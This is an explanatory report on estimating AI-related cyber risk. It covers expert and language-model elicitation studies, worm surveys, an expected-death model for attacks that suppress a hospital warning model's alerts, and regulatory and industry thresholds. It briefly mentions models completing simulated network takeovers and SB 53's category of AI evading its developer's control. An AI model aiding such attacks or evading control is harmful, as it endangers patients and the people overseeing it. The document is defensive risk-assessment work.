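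SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI helps attackers. It began with a 2025 pilot that linked one benchmark, Cybench, to one factor in a risk model. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each.

Murray and colleagues expanded this into a method with six steps. Analysts choose attack scenarios and divide each into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage. They estimate these factors for attackers without AI, then choose benchmarks that indicate what an AI model can do. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates.

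*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two of the nine involve sabotage of critical infrastructure, at a small facility and a large one.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on one of the nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on a small company. The model has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a complete set of answers takes 50 best guesses, each with a range and written reasons. Between the two rounds, the experts met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The process takes weeks or months.

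The experts differed far more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than on probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The researchers point out that this could simply be because a probability can't exceed 1. If one expert says 40 percent, another expert's estimate can be at most 2.5 times as high.

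The finding may therefore not apply to rare events. Estimates of 0.1 and 10 percent differ by less than ten percentage points, but the second gives a hundred times as many expected deaths. A panel on the hospital warning model would probably disagree most about A and the number of deaths, and could disagree just as much about P if P is very small.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they know their colleagues disagree. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some outliers were apparently about as confident as everyone else. The study had no true values to compare with, so they could still have been right. Experts also made simple mistakes, such as one who gave an estimate that was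 a third of the figure for attackers without AI and seems to have overlooked that figure.

### Language models as experts

The nine models require thousands of estimates, too many for a human panel, so for eight of them the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then looked through the answers for implausible values.

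In the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70 percent lower, their product would be 97 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

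The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same model with different instructions. They sometimes predicted that an AI that could solve harder tasks would help attackers less than a weaker one would, which makes no sense when the stronger AI can also solve all the easier tasks. A second round of answers didn't improve the estimates.

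These problems affect the main results. The best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine risk models and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers think the risk fell partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges for attackers with AI were also narrower and more symmetric than the ranges for attackers without it, which cuts off the worst outcomes and lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

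The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they consider the results useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Comparisons also need care, because a change in the shape of the ranges can make a risk appear to fall. For someone estimating deaths, the study is more useful as a worked example of the method than as a source of inputs.

### GovAI's survey on computer worms

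In a narrower GovAI study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about worms that destroy or encrypt data. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself, such as WannaCry, which disrupted the NHS in 2017. They think the main obstacle to building another worm like it is finding an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software without the victim clicking anything.

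The researchers invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts took part in the first wave in July and August 2025, though two experts completed only a shorter version. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters but only four experts. Participants estimated how capable and willing different kinds of attackers were. In the first wave they also estimated the total risk directly, once assuming no further progress in AI and once assuming that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. The second scenario also assumed that the AI model had no safeguards and that anyone could download it.

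| Median estimate for 2026 | Group | No further AI progress | AI enables elite exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups thought the assumed capability would roughly triple the chance of a very damaging worm. They disagreed more about the chance without it, which superforecasters put at 5 percent a year and experts at 12 percent. By the paper's estimates, only one worm between 2009 and 2025, NotPetya, reached $10 billion in damage, a rate of about 6 percent a year. The superforecasters' figure is close to that rate, and the experts' is about double it. There were so few experts that one different answer could have noticeably moved their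 median.

The estimates of expected damage are harder to believe. Halstead and Righetti find the figures without further AI progress implausible, noting that they are about ten times the historical average of around $1 billion a year. Very small probabilities may explain much of the gap. Participants divided their probability among ranges of damage, and the median superforecaster assigned a 0.1 percent chance to damage of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. That range alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage. Few people can tell whether 0.1 percent is more accurate than 0.01 percent, but the choice could determine most of the result. An estimate of expected deaths has the same problem if experts assign a token probability to an attack that kills 100,000 people.

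The groups roughly agreed on the size of the risk from the first major worm but disagreed substantially about which attackers would cause it. Agreement on a total is weaker evidence when people reach it for different reasons, because their errors may cancel out by chance.

### Two broader surveys

Some surveys have far more participants but ask about AI in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study by a team that included researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland. Of the 272 experts recruited in 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk. For each kind they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

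The top level, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or comparable harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that level if governments and companies took no new measures. They gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance, or 12 percent with practical, affordable safeguards.

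One of the 24 categories covers attacks on AI systems, and 103 of the participants claimed expertise in it. Participants' estimates put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent or more in all 24 categories, even with safeguards. These probabilities can't be converted into expected deaths because the top level of the severity scale combines outcomes as different as a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, which is equivalent to 20,000 deaths if preventing one death is worth $5 million. An attack on a hospital AI model that killed 50 people would fall only in the middle level, which covers 1 to 99 deaths.

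The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey with a lower threshold. In May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent for AI experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the general public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

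The experts and superforecasters estimated that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. For the median expert, that implies roughly a 15 percent chance by 2031, or 3 to 4 percent a year. At $5 million per death, 50 deaths are equivalent to $250 million, far below the financial loss in the threshold, so the death toll is probably much easier to reach.

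Both surveys estimate the danger from every AI system in the world, so an operator can't use them to judge a particular warning model without knowing what share of that danger comes from attacks on systems like its own. The institute's figure is more useful for checking many local estimates together. Suppose 20 suppliers of hospital AI each calculate a 1 percent annual chance of an attack that kills at least 50 people. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is 18 percent a year, about five times what the median expert implied for AI-driven events of every kind. Either the suppliers' estimates are too high, the experts' estimate is too low, or the experts weren't counting attacks on AI as AI-driven events.

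### How far to trust a panel

In GovAI's survey, the median expert expected AI to enable elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. In April 2026, Anthropic described tests in which Claude Mythos wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while an earlier Claude model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti say that both forecasts now look conservative, and that a freely available model as capable as Mythos might meet the survey's condition. One missed forecast is not enough to discredit a panel, but it is a good reason to widen the range of any uplift estimate made in 2025, especially upwards.

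Selection may bias the results in the other direction. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend hours answering questions about its dangers. Of the 826 invitees Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 took part. Saeri and colleagues also cite research which found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The worm survey fits that pattern, with specialists at 41 percent and superforecasters at 15 percent, but in the Forecasting Research Institute survey the superforecasters gave the higher figure. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias simply by reducing every specialist's estimate.

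Adding more experts helps less than one might expect, because they read the same reports and know the same incidents. In GovAI's survey, everyone received the same 16-page background document. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth only as much as this many independent ones:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, nine experts are only as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and 272 experts are as informative as 2.0. If the correlation is 0.1, nine experts are equivalent to 5 independent ones and 272 to about 10. It would be better to recruit a few people with different sources of information, such as a nurse, a security tester and an insurer, than a hundred who follow the same cybersecurity news.

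Feedback could show which experts are reliable, but it comes too slowly for rare events. Suppose one group puts the yearly chance of a worm that does $10 billion in damage at 12 percent, and another puts it at 5 percent. A year without such a worm has an 88 percent chance if the first group is right and a 95 percent chance if the second is. It would take 39 such years in a row for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

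Training and scoring help on questions answered within months. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that a tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent over a year-long forecasting tournament. Scoring probably helps by identifying good forecasters, as Cooke's method does. Halstead and Righetti cite a recent study suggesting that a small number of skilled traders are largely responsible for the accuracy of prediction markets. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to attacks that have never happened. A good election forecaster will probably avoid common errors, such as ignoring past frequencies, but may not know how nurses respond when automated alerts stop.

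### Three questions about an AI system under attack

SaferAI and GovAI both asked about attackers who use AI. The answers help estimate uplift, but not P, Q or r when an AI system is the target. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, lists a more relevant question about whether a cyberattack targeting AI systems will cause a significant blackout in the US before 2028. Forecasters gave this a 9 percent chance. That figure combines every step from the attempt to the blackout, so we can't tell from it which step they thought unlikely.

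Separate questions about each step would be more useful, and different people should answer them. For the hospital warning model, they might be:

1. Of every 1,000 intruders who get into the network of a US hospital with a warning model in 2027, how many will deliberately alter the model, its input or its output?
2. An attacker silently suppresses all the alerts in a hospital at 9 a.m. on a weekday. In how many of 100 such hospitals would staff notice within six hours and successfully return to manual checks?
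3. Ten hospitals lose their alerts for two days without noticing. Of the 300 high-risk patients exposed, about 56 would have died in hospital even with the alerts working. How many more will die?

The first question is for people who investigate break-ins, and their answer would replace the guess of one in 200. The question covers only deliberate changes because accidental shutdowns caused by ransomware belong in a separate scenario. Investigators could later check the answer against a sample of real intrusions, although they might miss well-hidden tampering.

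Nurses and ward managers should answer the second question. It covers both noticing the failure and carrying out the fallback, so their answer gives Q directly. If they say 40 of 100, for example, Q is 0.6. A drill that withholds alerts from ward staff could test the answer within weeks, provided that a separate team still sees the alerts and steps in when a patient needs help. The results would also show which experts had estimated well, which is the kind of test Cooke's method needs.

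The third question is for doctors who treat deteriorating patients. The answer is a number of deaths because people may find that easier to picture than a relative increase in risk. An answer of 2 means r is about 0.04, and an answer of 13 means r is about 0.23. No hospital could ethically run this experiment, but doctors could review the records of past patients whose alerts came late or not at all, and judge how many would have survived with earlier treatment.

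## What does a full estimate look like, and what decisions can it support?

To calculate expected deaths, an analyst multiplies the values of the six factors. Suppose 400 hospitals share one warning model, and attackers try to suppress its alerts at all of them at once. All the inputs below are illustrative, and A and P are entirely invented because nobody has observed such an attack.

| Factor | Value | Reason |
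|---|---|---|
| A, attempts per year | 0.5 | One attempt every two years |
| P, chance that an attempt stops the alerts | 0.1 | The supplier's defences stop nine in ten |
| Q, chance that nobody catches it in time | 0.3 | Lower than the 0.58 for one hospital in the earlier nursing example, because staff at any hospital can warn the rest |
| N, people exposed | 60,000 | 150 inpatients at each hospital when the attack begins, ignoring later admissions |
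| b, baseline risk of death | 3% | Close to the death rates in the US ransomware study |
| r, relative increase | 3% | Far below the increase in a full outage |

Harmful attacks happen 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015 times a year, which is a yearly chance of about 1.5 percent. Of the 60,000 patients, 1,800 would die in hospital without an attack, and a 3 percent increase in deaths adds 54. Expected deaths from attacks are 0.015 × 54, or 0.81 a year.

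The choice of r matters as much as any other input. Hospital deaths rose by 20 to 34 percent when ransomware shut down whole hospitals, and using that range for r would give 360 to 612 extra deaths here. But in this attack staff lose only one kind of alert and still have their records, scans and laboratory results. The earlier sepsis example gave an r of about 4 percent for high-risk patients who lose the alerts. If 20 of each hospital's 150 inpatients are high-risk and 18.6 percent of them die, they account for 3.7 of the hospital's 4.5 expected deaths, so a 4 percent increase in their deaths alone raises the total by about 3 percent.

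This is one scenario. A complete estimate would add others, such as an attack on one hospital or a model that gives false scores for months, each with its own six numbers.

### One shared weakness or 400 separate ones

Now suppose that every hospital has its own model with its own vulnerability, and that each hospital independently faces a 1.5 percent yearly chance of a harmful attack. About six hospitals suffer an attack each year, but each attack causes only 0.135 extra deaths on average.

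| | One shared weakness | 400 separate weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Chance of at least one death in a year | 1.5% | About 53% |
| Chance of 50 or more deaths in a year | 1.5% | Practically zero |

If the hospitals had separate weaknesses, attacks would have to succeed at about 370 of the 400 in one year for a typical toll to reach 50. Even if the true average were nine times as high, at 7.3 deaths a year, a toll of 50 would still be practically impossible. If the hospitals shared a weakness, random variation would keep the toll below 50 in about a quarter of attacks, but the rest of this example ignores this effect.

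The two means are equal only because attackers in the second case make 200 attempts a year instead of 0.5, which gives each of the 400 hospitals the same yearly chance. If they still made only 0.5 attempts a year, and each reached one hospital, expected deaths would fall to 0.002. A shared model may therefore be worse on both measures, because one success brings the attacker so much more. But a large supplier can probably afford better security than most hospitals, which would lower P for the shared model.

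Separate products can also share a cloud service or an underlying language model. If a tenth of the 1.5 percent came from such a shared component, the chance of an attack that kills 54 people would still be 0.15 percent each year.

### How uncertain is the result?

Suppose A, P, Q and r each have a 90 percent range from a third of the stated value to three times it. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, suits ranges like these. Multiplying the extremes would give a factor of 81 either way, but all four inputs are unlikely to be far too high or far too low together. If they are independent, their ranges combine like this:

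Combined factor = e^√(4 × (ln 3)²) = 3² = 9

The 90 percent range therefore runs from 0.09 to 7.3 deaths a year. If A and P rose and fell together, perhaps because better AI tools let attackers try more often and succeed more often, the factor would be nearly 15 instead of 9.

The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median because a few very high values pull it up. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, here ln 9 / 1.645 or about 1.34, then

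Mean / median = e^(σ²/2) ≈ 2.4

If the inputs are medians, the median estimate is 0.81 deaths and the expected number is about 2.0. If the inputs are means, the expected number is 0.81 deaths and the median is 0.33.

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but P and Q are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. With a median of 0.3, Q exceeds 1 in about 4 percent of random draws. Capping those draws at 1 lowers the mean by only 3 percent. If the median were 0.6, 22 percent of draws would exceed 1, and a distribution limited to values between 0 and 1, such as the beta, would be better.

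The uncertainty also changes the chance of large death tolls. In this table, the inputs are medians and Q has a cap of 1.

| Extra deaths in a year | Chance with fixed inputs | Chance with uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 50 or more | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 or more | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 200 or more | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The chance of 50 or more deaths hardly changes, because attacks become more frequent on average but nearly half of them now kill fewer than 50 people. The chance of 100 or more deaths rises about fiftyfold. A hospital system that used the fixed inputs to plan its spare capacity would be unprepared for the worst cases.

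### Which measurement would help most?

When all four inputs are equally uncertain, measuring any one of them perfectly narrows the combined range from a factor of 9 to 6.7. But A is probably the least certain, because attackers' tools changed so much in 2026. Suppose its range is a factor of 10 either way, from 0.05 to 5 attempts a year, while P, Q and r keep their factor of 3.

| Better evidence | Range of the result, either way |
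|---|---|
| None | Factor of 20 |
| Exact value of P, Q or r (any one) | Factor of 16 |
| Range of A narrowed from a factor of 10 to 3 | Factor of 9 |
| Exact value of A | Factor of 6.7 |

Even a rough improvement in the least certain input would improve the estimate more than perfect knowledge of any other input. That improvement may be the hardest to get, since it would take pooled reports from investigators of many break-ins. But a hospital can measure Q in a few weeks of drills, so Q may be the best place to start.

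A narrower range is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Sometimes the decision doesn't depend on A at all.

### Comparing two defences

Suppose the supplier can afford one of two defences. A monitoring service that raises the alarm when alerts stop arriving would lower Q from 0.3 to 0.1. Requiring two people to approve every software update would lower P from 0.1 to 0.05.

| Defence | Expected deaths per year | Deaths averted per year |
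|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Two-person approval | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Both | 0.135 | 0.675 |

Monitoring averts a third more deaths than two-person approval whatever the values of A, N, b and r, because they multiply both results equally. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of nine can therefore still rank defences. The ranking depends only on how much each defence changes P or Q, which the supplier can test. The benefits overlap, so once monitoring is in place, two-person approval averts only another 0.135 deaths.

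The total does affect whether either defence is worth its price. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangerous industrial sites, gave its inspectors a method for judging this in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn. The guidance valued preventing one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008. Site operators had to adopt a reasonable safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For the greatest tolerable risks, the guidance mentions a suggested upper limit on cost of ten times the benefit.

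At that value, monitoring is worth £0.89 million a year, and a regulator using the full factor of ten could require it at a cost of up to £8.9 million a year. The benefit would be only £0.1 million a year if the death estimate were nine times too high, and £8 million if it were nine times too low. A service costing £50,000 a year would be worth buying anywhere in that range. One costing £3 million might not be, so the supplier would need better evidence about A before buying it.

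### Do existing risk limits apply?

Other industries have numerical limits on deadly accidents, but the 1.5 percent may not be directly comparable to them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets limits for individual deaths and for accidents that kill many people. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives guidance to aircraft manufacturers. California's AI law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also has a casualty threshold.

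| Criterion | Stated level | The example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, many deaths | 50 or more in one accident: at most 1 in 5,000 per year | 1 in 67 per year | Major industrial sites |
| HSE, one person | Below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable | 1 in 5.4 million for someone who spends five days in hospital | Risks to workers and the public |
| FAA | Catastrophic failure: about 1 in a billion per flight hour | 1 in 580,000 per hour, or 1 in 230 million per hospital-hour | Airliner systems |
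| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, at no stated frequency | 54 deaths | The most powerful general-purpose AI models |

The risk in the example is 75 times HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths. Even at the low end of the 90 percent range for A × P × Q, about 0.2 percent a year, the risk is still 11 times the limit.

HSE's limit doesn't legally or logically cover a hospital warning model, though. HSE based the limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Patients also benefit from the warning model, while people living beside a chemical plant may get little from the plant. Removing the model to meet the limit could lead to far more than 0.81 extra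 deaths a year if the model works as well as the New Jersey study suggests.

The same example easily passes HSE's test for individual risk. Someone who spends five days a year in hospital has a 5 in 365 chance of being there when an attack begins. Multiplying that by the 0.015 harmful attacks a year and the 0.09 percent extra risk of death gives an added annual risk of death of about 1 in 5.4 million. HSE recognises that a low average risk to each person can still add up to an unacceptable total, so it considers the total as well.

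A limit on single accidents can also favor a change that doesn't reduce expected deaths. If the hospitals split evenly between two unrelated models, each with a 1.5 percent yearly chance of a harmful attack, one attack would kill about 27 people. The 50-death limit would no longer apply, but expected deaths would still be 0.81. One reason to value the split anyway is that 27 deaths at once strain emergency services less than 54. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that decisions about safety spending should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The withdrawn inspectors' guidance nevertheless used expected deaths as its preferred measure, after researchers questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight.

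Aviation's limit is even harder to transfer. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from a target of one accident per 10 million flight hours, divided among roughly 100 kinds of failure that could each destroy an aircraft. The example exceeds the limit by a factor of about 1,700 if the shared model counts as one system, but only by a factor of about four if every hospital counts separately. The aviation rule doesn't specify which comparison is right. More importantly, the FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the outside events that manufacturers must consider.

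The FAA's design rules are more useful here than its number. They allow no single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely, and they count failures with a common cause as a single failure. By that standard, one vulnerability that could kill dozens of patients across 400 hospitals would be unacceptable whatever the estimate of A.

The FAA also has a rule for failures that stay hidden until something else goes wrong. A silent alert system is similar, because it does no harm until a patient deteriorates. Under the rule, manufacturers should eliminate such failures where practical. Where that isn't practical, one accepted approach is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time a failure can stay hidden at or below 1 in 1,000. In the example, attackers stop the alerts 0.05 times a year (A × P), so hospitals would need to test the alerts at least once a week to meet this limit.

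The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. Manufacturers must instead show that the crew will recognise a failure and can reasonably be expected to handle it in time. Hospitals could demand the same kind of evidence from drills instead of accepting a supplier's guess at Q.

SB 53 sets a casualty threshold close to the toll in the example, but the example otherwise doesn't fit the law. The law covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than a typical warning model would use. Its definition of catastrophic risk also requires the AI to help create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. When an attacker suppresses a warning model's alerts, the model does none of these things.

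A different part of SB 53 could apply to a hospital product built on one of these very large models. If someone gained unauthorised access to the model's weights or altered them, and even one patient was injured or died as a result, the developer would have to report the incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Falsified blood pressure readings would not count, because falsifying them doesn't involve the weights. The law sets no maximum acceptable probability of harm, and a California State Assembly analysis describes its approach as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

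### A formula for common AI thresholds

In their July 2026 paper on harmonised thresholds, Anterola and colleagues try to give AI companies a common minimum standard. Each company now decides for itself when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Some companies' thresholds describe what a model can do and others the harm it could cause, so outsiders can't easily compare them. The paper translates them into one unit:

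Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

This calculation has the same structure as the equation for expected deaths, but it measures harm in dollars and covers attackers who use AI as a tool. It includes ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For each one, it subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with AI. It then adjusts for who can use the model, counting a freely downloadable model as twice as harmful as one that the public can use only through the developer's servers.

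The estimate for a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview is $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release allows.

Anterola and colleagues are unusually open about how much of this is guesswork. They took a published estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly cybercrime damage (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and chose inputs for ten kinds of attack so that their damages add up to that figure. One row implies 1.2 successful attacks a year that each cost $10 billion. That looks high, since GovAI counted only one computer worm that did so much damage between 2009 and 2025. The adjustments for access have no published source, and the calculation leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. The researchers ran no Monte Carlo simulation, so the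 result's only range comes from varying the $500 billion.

One of the success rates, the chance that an attacker takes over a company's network, has two estimates. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs, which gives 0.60. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives 0.084, about a seventh as much. The main calculation uses 0.60. Using 0.084 instead would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. The change is fairly small because 73 percent of the total comes from cheap, common crimes such as phishing.

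Comparing the $67.9 billion total with the $1 billion reference level can't separate a highly capable hacking model from a much weaker one. By this calculation, even a model that never completed the simulated attack would cause $49.9 billion of extra harm, about 50 times the reference level. The reference level comes from SB 53, where it refers to damage from one incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the $1 billion figure only for scale.

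The lowest proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It requires stronger safeguards as soon as a model can complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. This is much easier to check, but it soon becomes outdated. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over a harder simulated network in every run, so only higher thresholds could still distinguish between the leading models.

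### Should the numbers decide or inform?

Events in April 2026 illustrate the case for binding thresholds. As Anterola and colleagues describe, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI added safeguards because it judged that the model had reached a published threshold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. If one company can claim to meet the same commitments as its rivals while keeping its standards vague, the others are under pressure to relax theirs.

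Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative despite the uncertainty, so that people can tell when they are approaching one. They find that many existing thresholds have little connection to evidence. Murray and colleagues add that numbers make mistakes easier to find. A predicted tenfold rise in damage can be compared with the next year's losses, while a warning that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to disprove.

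That works for common crimes but much less well for rare disasters. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 1.5 percent a year would take about 200 years without a harmful attack on the warning model.

Anterola and colleagues faced the same problem with biological weapons and decided there was too little evidence to set a numerical limit. They point out that nobody can test such a model against attacks that have never happened. In this respect, fatal attacks on hospital AI are more like biological attacks than phishing, for which there are plenty of records.

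A binding limit on the total would also tempt operators to choose convenient inputs. A supplier could get the example under HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 just by dividing A, P and Q by about 4.2 each, to 0.12, 0.024 and 0.07. An inspector might find all three optimistic but would struggle to prove any of them wrong, especially A.

Regulators with long experience of such limits don't rely on them alone. The FAA says numerical analysis should complement engineering judgment and is generally not enough by itself to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. HSE calls its criteria guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense" and expects companies to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimate. Under that approach, a hospital supplier couldn't use a low estimate to justify skipping ordinary security updates.

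Uncertainty is a poor reason to keep an estimate secret. In its document on the risks of nuclear power, HSE took the view that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks, although many experts thought such numbers too uncertain and too difficult for people to grasp. For the warning model, an accurate account would give the range of 0.09 to 7.3 deaths a year, because publishing only 0.81 would make the estimate look more precise than it is. It would also explain that the deaths would probably come all at once, after many years with none.

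Numbers seem most suitable for making decisions when someone can test them. A regulator could require hospitals to catch suppressed alerts in time in at least 90 percent of drills, and a hospital could demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence by passing about 30 drills without a miss. Nobody can run a similar test for the number of attackers, so the estimate of total deaths, which depends on that number, should inform decisions rather than determine them. An estimate far above a sensible limit for every plausible set of inputs is a strong reason to act, but an estimate just below the limit is very weak evidence that the system is safe.

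## Can a death be traced to a particular vulnerability?

Whether an attack killed a particular patient and how many people it killed in total are separate questions, and investigators can sometimes answer only one of them. In 2021, CISA said that no deaths had been directly attributed to cyberattacks on hospitals, but that the attacks' effect was measurable in excess deaths, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges Ransomware Attack Resulted in Hospital Baby Death*. Prosecutors and bereaved families need an answer about one patient, but an operator could check its estimate of expected deaths after a real attack using only the total.

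### Three deaths during ransomware attacks

Officials or lawyers have examined at least three deaths during ransomware attacks in detail. None of the attacks targeted AI.

The attack on Synnovis, the company that tests blood for London hospitals, began on June 3, 2024. It delayed more than 11,000 appointments, and Synnovis did not fully restore its services until December, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). One patient at King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust died unexpectedly during the disruption. The trust investigated and found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result", according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. The trust withheld the other factors to protect the patient's confidentiality, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS*.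 Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the patient would have lived with a prompt result.

Sources give three different counts of the less serious harm from the same attack. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) gives the first two, and the BBC reported the third, which came from the Health Service Journal.

| Count | Severe harm | Moderate harm | Low harm |
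|---|---|---|---|
| Local NHS board, November 2024 | 0 | 5 | 114 |
| NHS data obtained by Bloomberg, January 2025 | At least 2 | At least 11 | More than 120 |
| Health Service Journal, later in 2025 | 1 | 14 | About 155 |

Staff linked nearly 600 incidents to the attack, and patients' care suffered in 170 of them. The reported number of severe cases rose from none to at least two and then fell to one, perhaps because reviewers reclassified a case or because the counts covered different areas. None of the counts lists deaths separately, and they include only harm that somebody noticed and linked to the attack.

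Prosecutors investigated whether a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital caused a patient's death, but did not establish that it did. Because of the attack, in September 2020, an ambulance had to take a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, to another city. The diversion delayed her treatment by an hour, and she died that night. Pressman (2020), in *Fact check*, recounts that The New York Times called it "the first known death from a cyberattack".

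The prosecutors ordered an autopsy, consulted doctors and reconstructed events minute by minute. *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a Wired article in which the chief prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, said the woman was so ill that she would have died at any hospital. Another prosecutor said only that a causal link "could not be established", according to TechTarget's *Potential ransomware-related death still under investigation*. The second statement is weaker because it leaves open that the delay may have mattered. The correction spread more slowly than the original story, and Microsoft cited the death that November in a blog post about the dangers of cyberattacks.

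The Alabama case has the most direct evidence of what would have happened without the attack, but no court ruled on it. Springhill Medical Center's computers were down for eight days in July 2019. Nicko Silar was born there during the outage with the umbilical cord around her neck, suffered severe brain damage, and died nine months later. Her mother alleged in a lawsuit that the outage had cut off the fetal heart readings at the nurses' station, leaving only a paper record at the bedside. In texts to the nurse manager, the doctor, Katelyn Parnell, wrote "This was preventable," according to SecureWorld, and said that she would have delivered the baby by caesarean section if she had seen the readings.

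Parnell already knew the outcome when she wrote the text, which shifts responsibility towards the people who had not alerted her. The hospital replied that she knew the systems were down and had decided the delivery was safe. The Associated Press (2021) reported that both denied wrongdoing. According to Gooding (2024), an expert report for the case concluded that the outage had raised the clinical risk and that the ward had no standard process for managing it. A higher risk does not prove that the outage caused this injury. The two sides agreed on a settlement in April 2024, but a month later the mother alleged that the hospital had refused to pay, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

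More claims of this kind are pending. Kettering Health, an Ohio hospital group, faces more than 200 lawsuits over a ransomware attack in May 2025, according to Journal-News' *Kettering Health faces hundreds of lawsuits stemming from 2025 cyberattack*. Many come from patients who say that delays harmed them. One says she could not refill her pain medication after surgery on a blocked artery.

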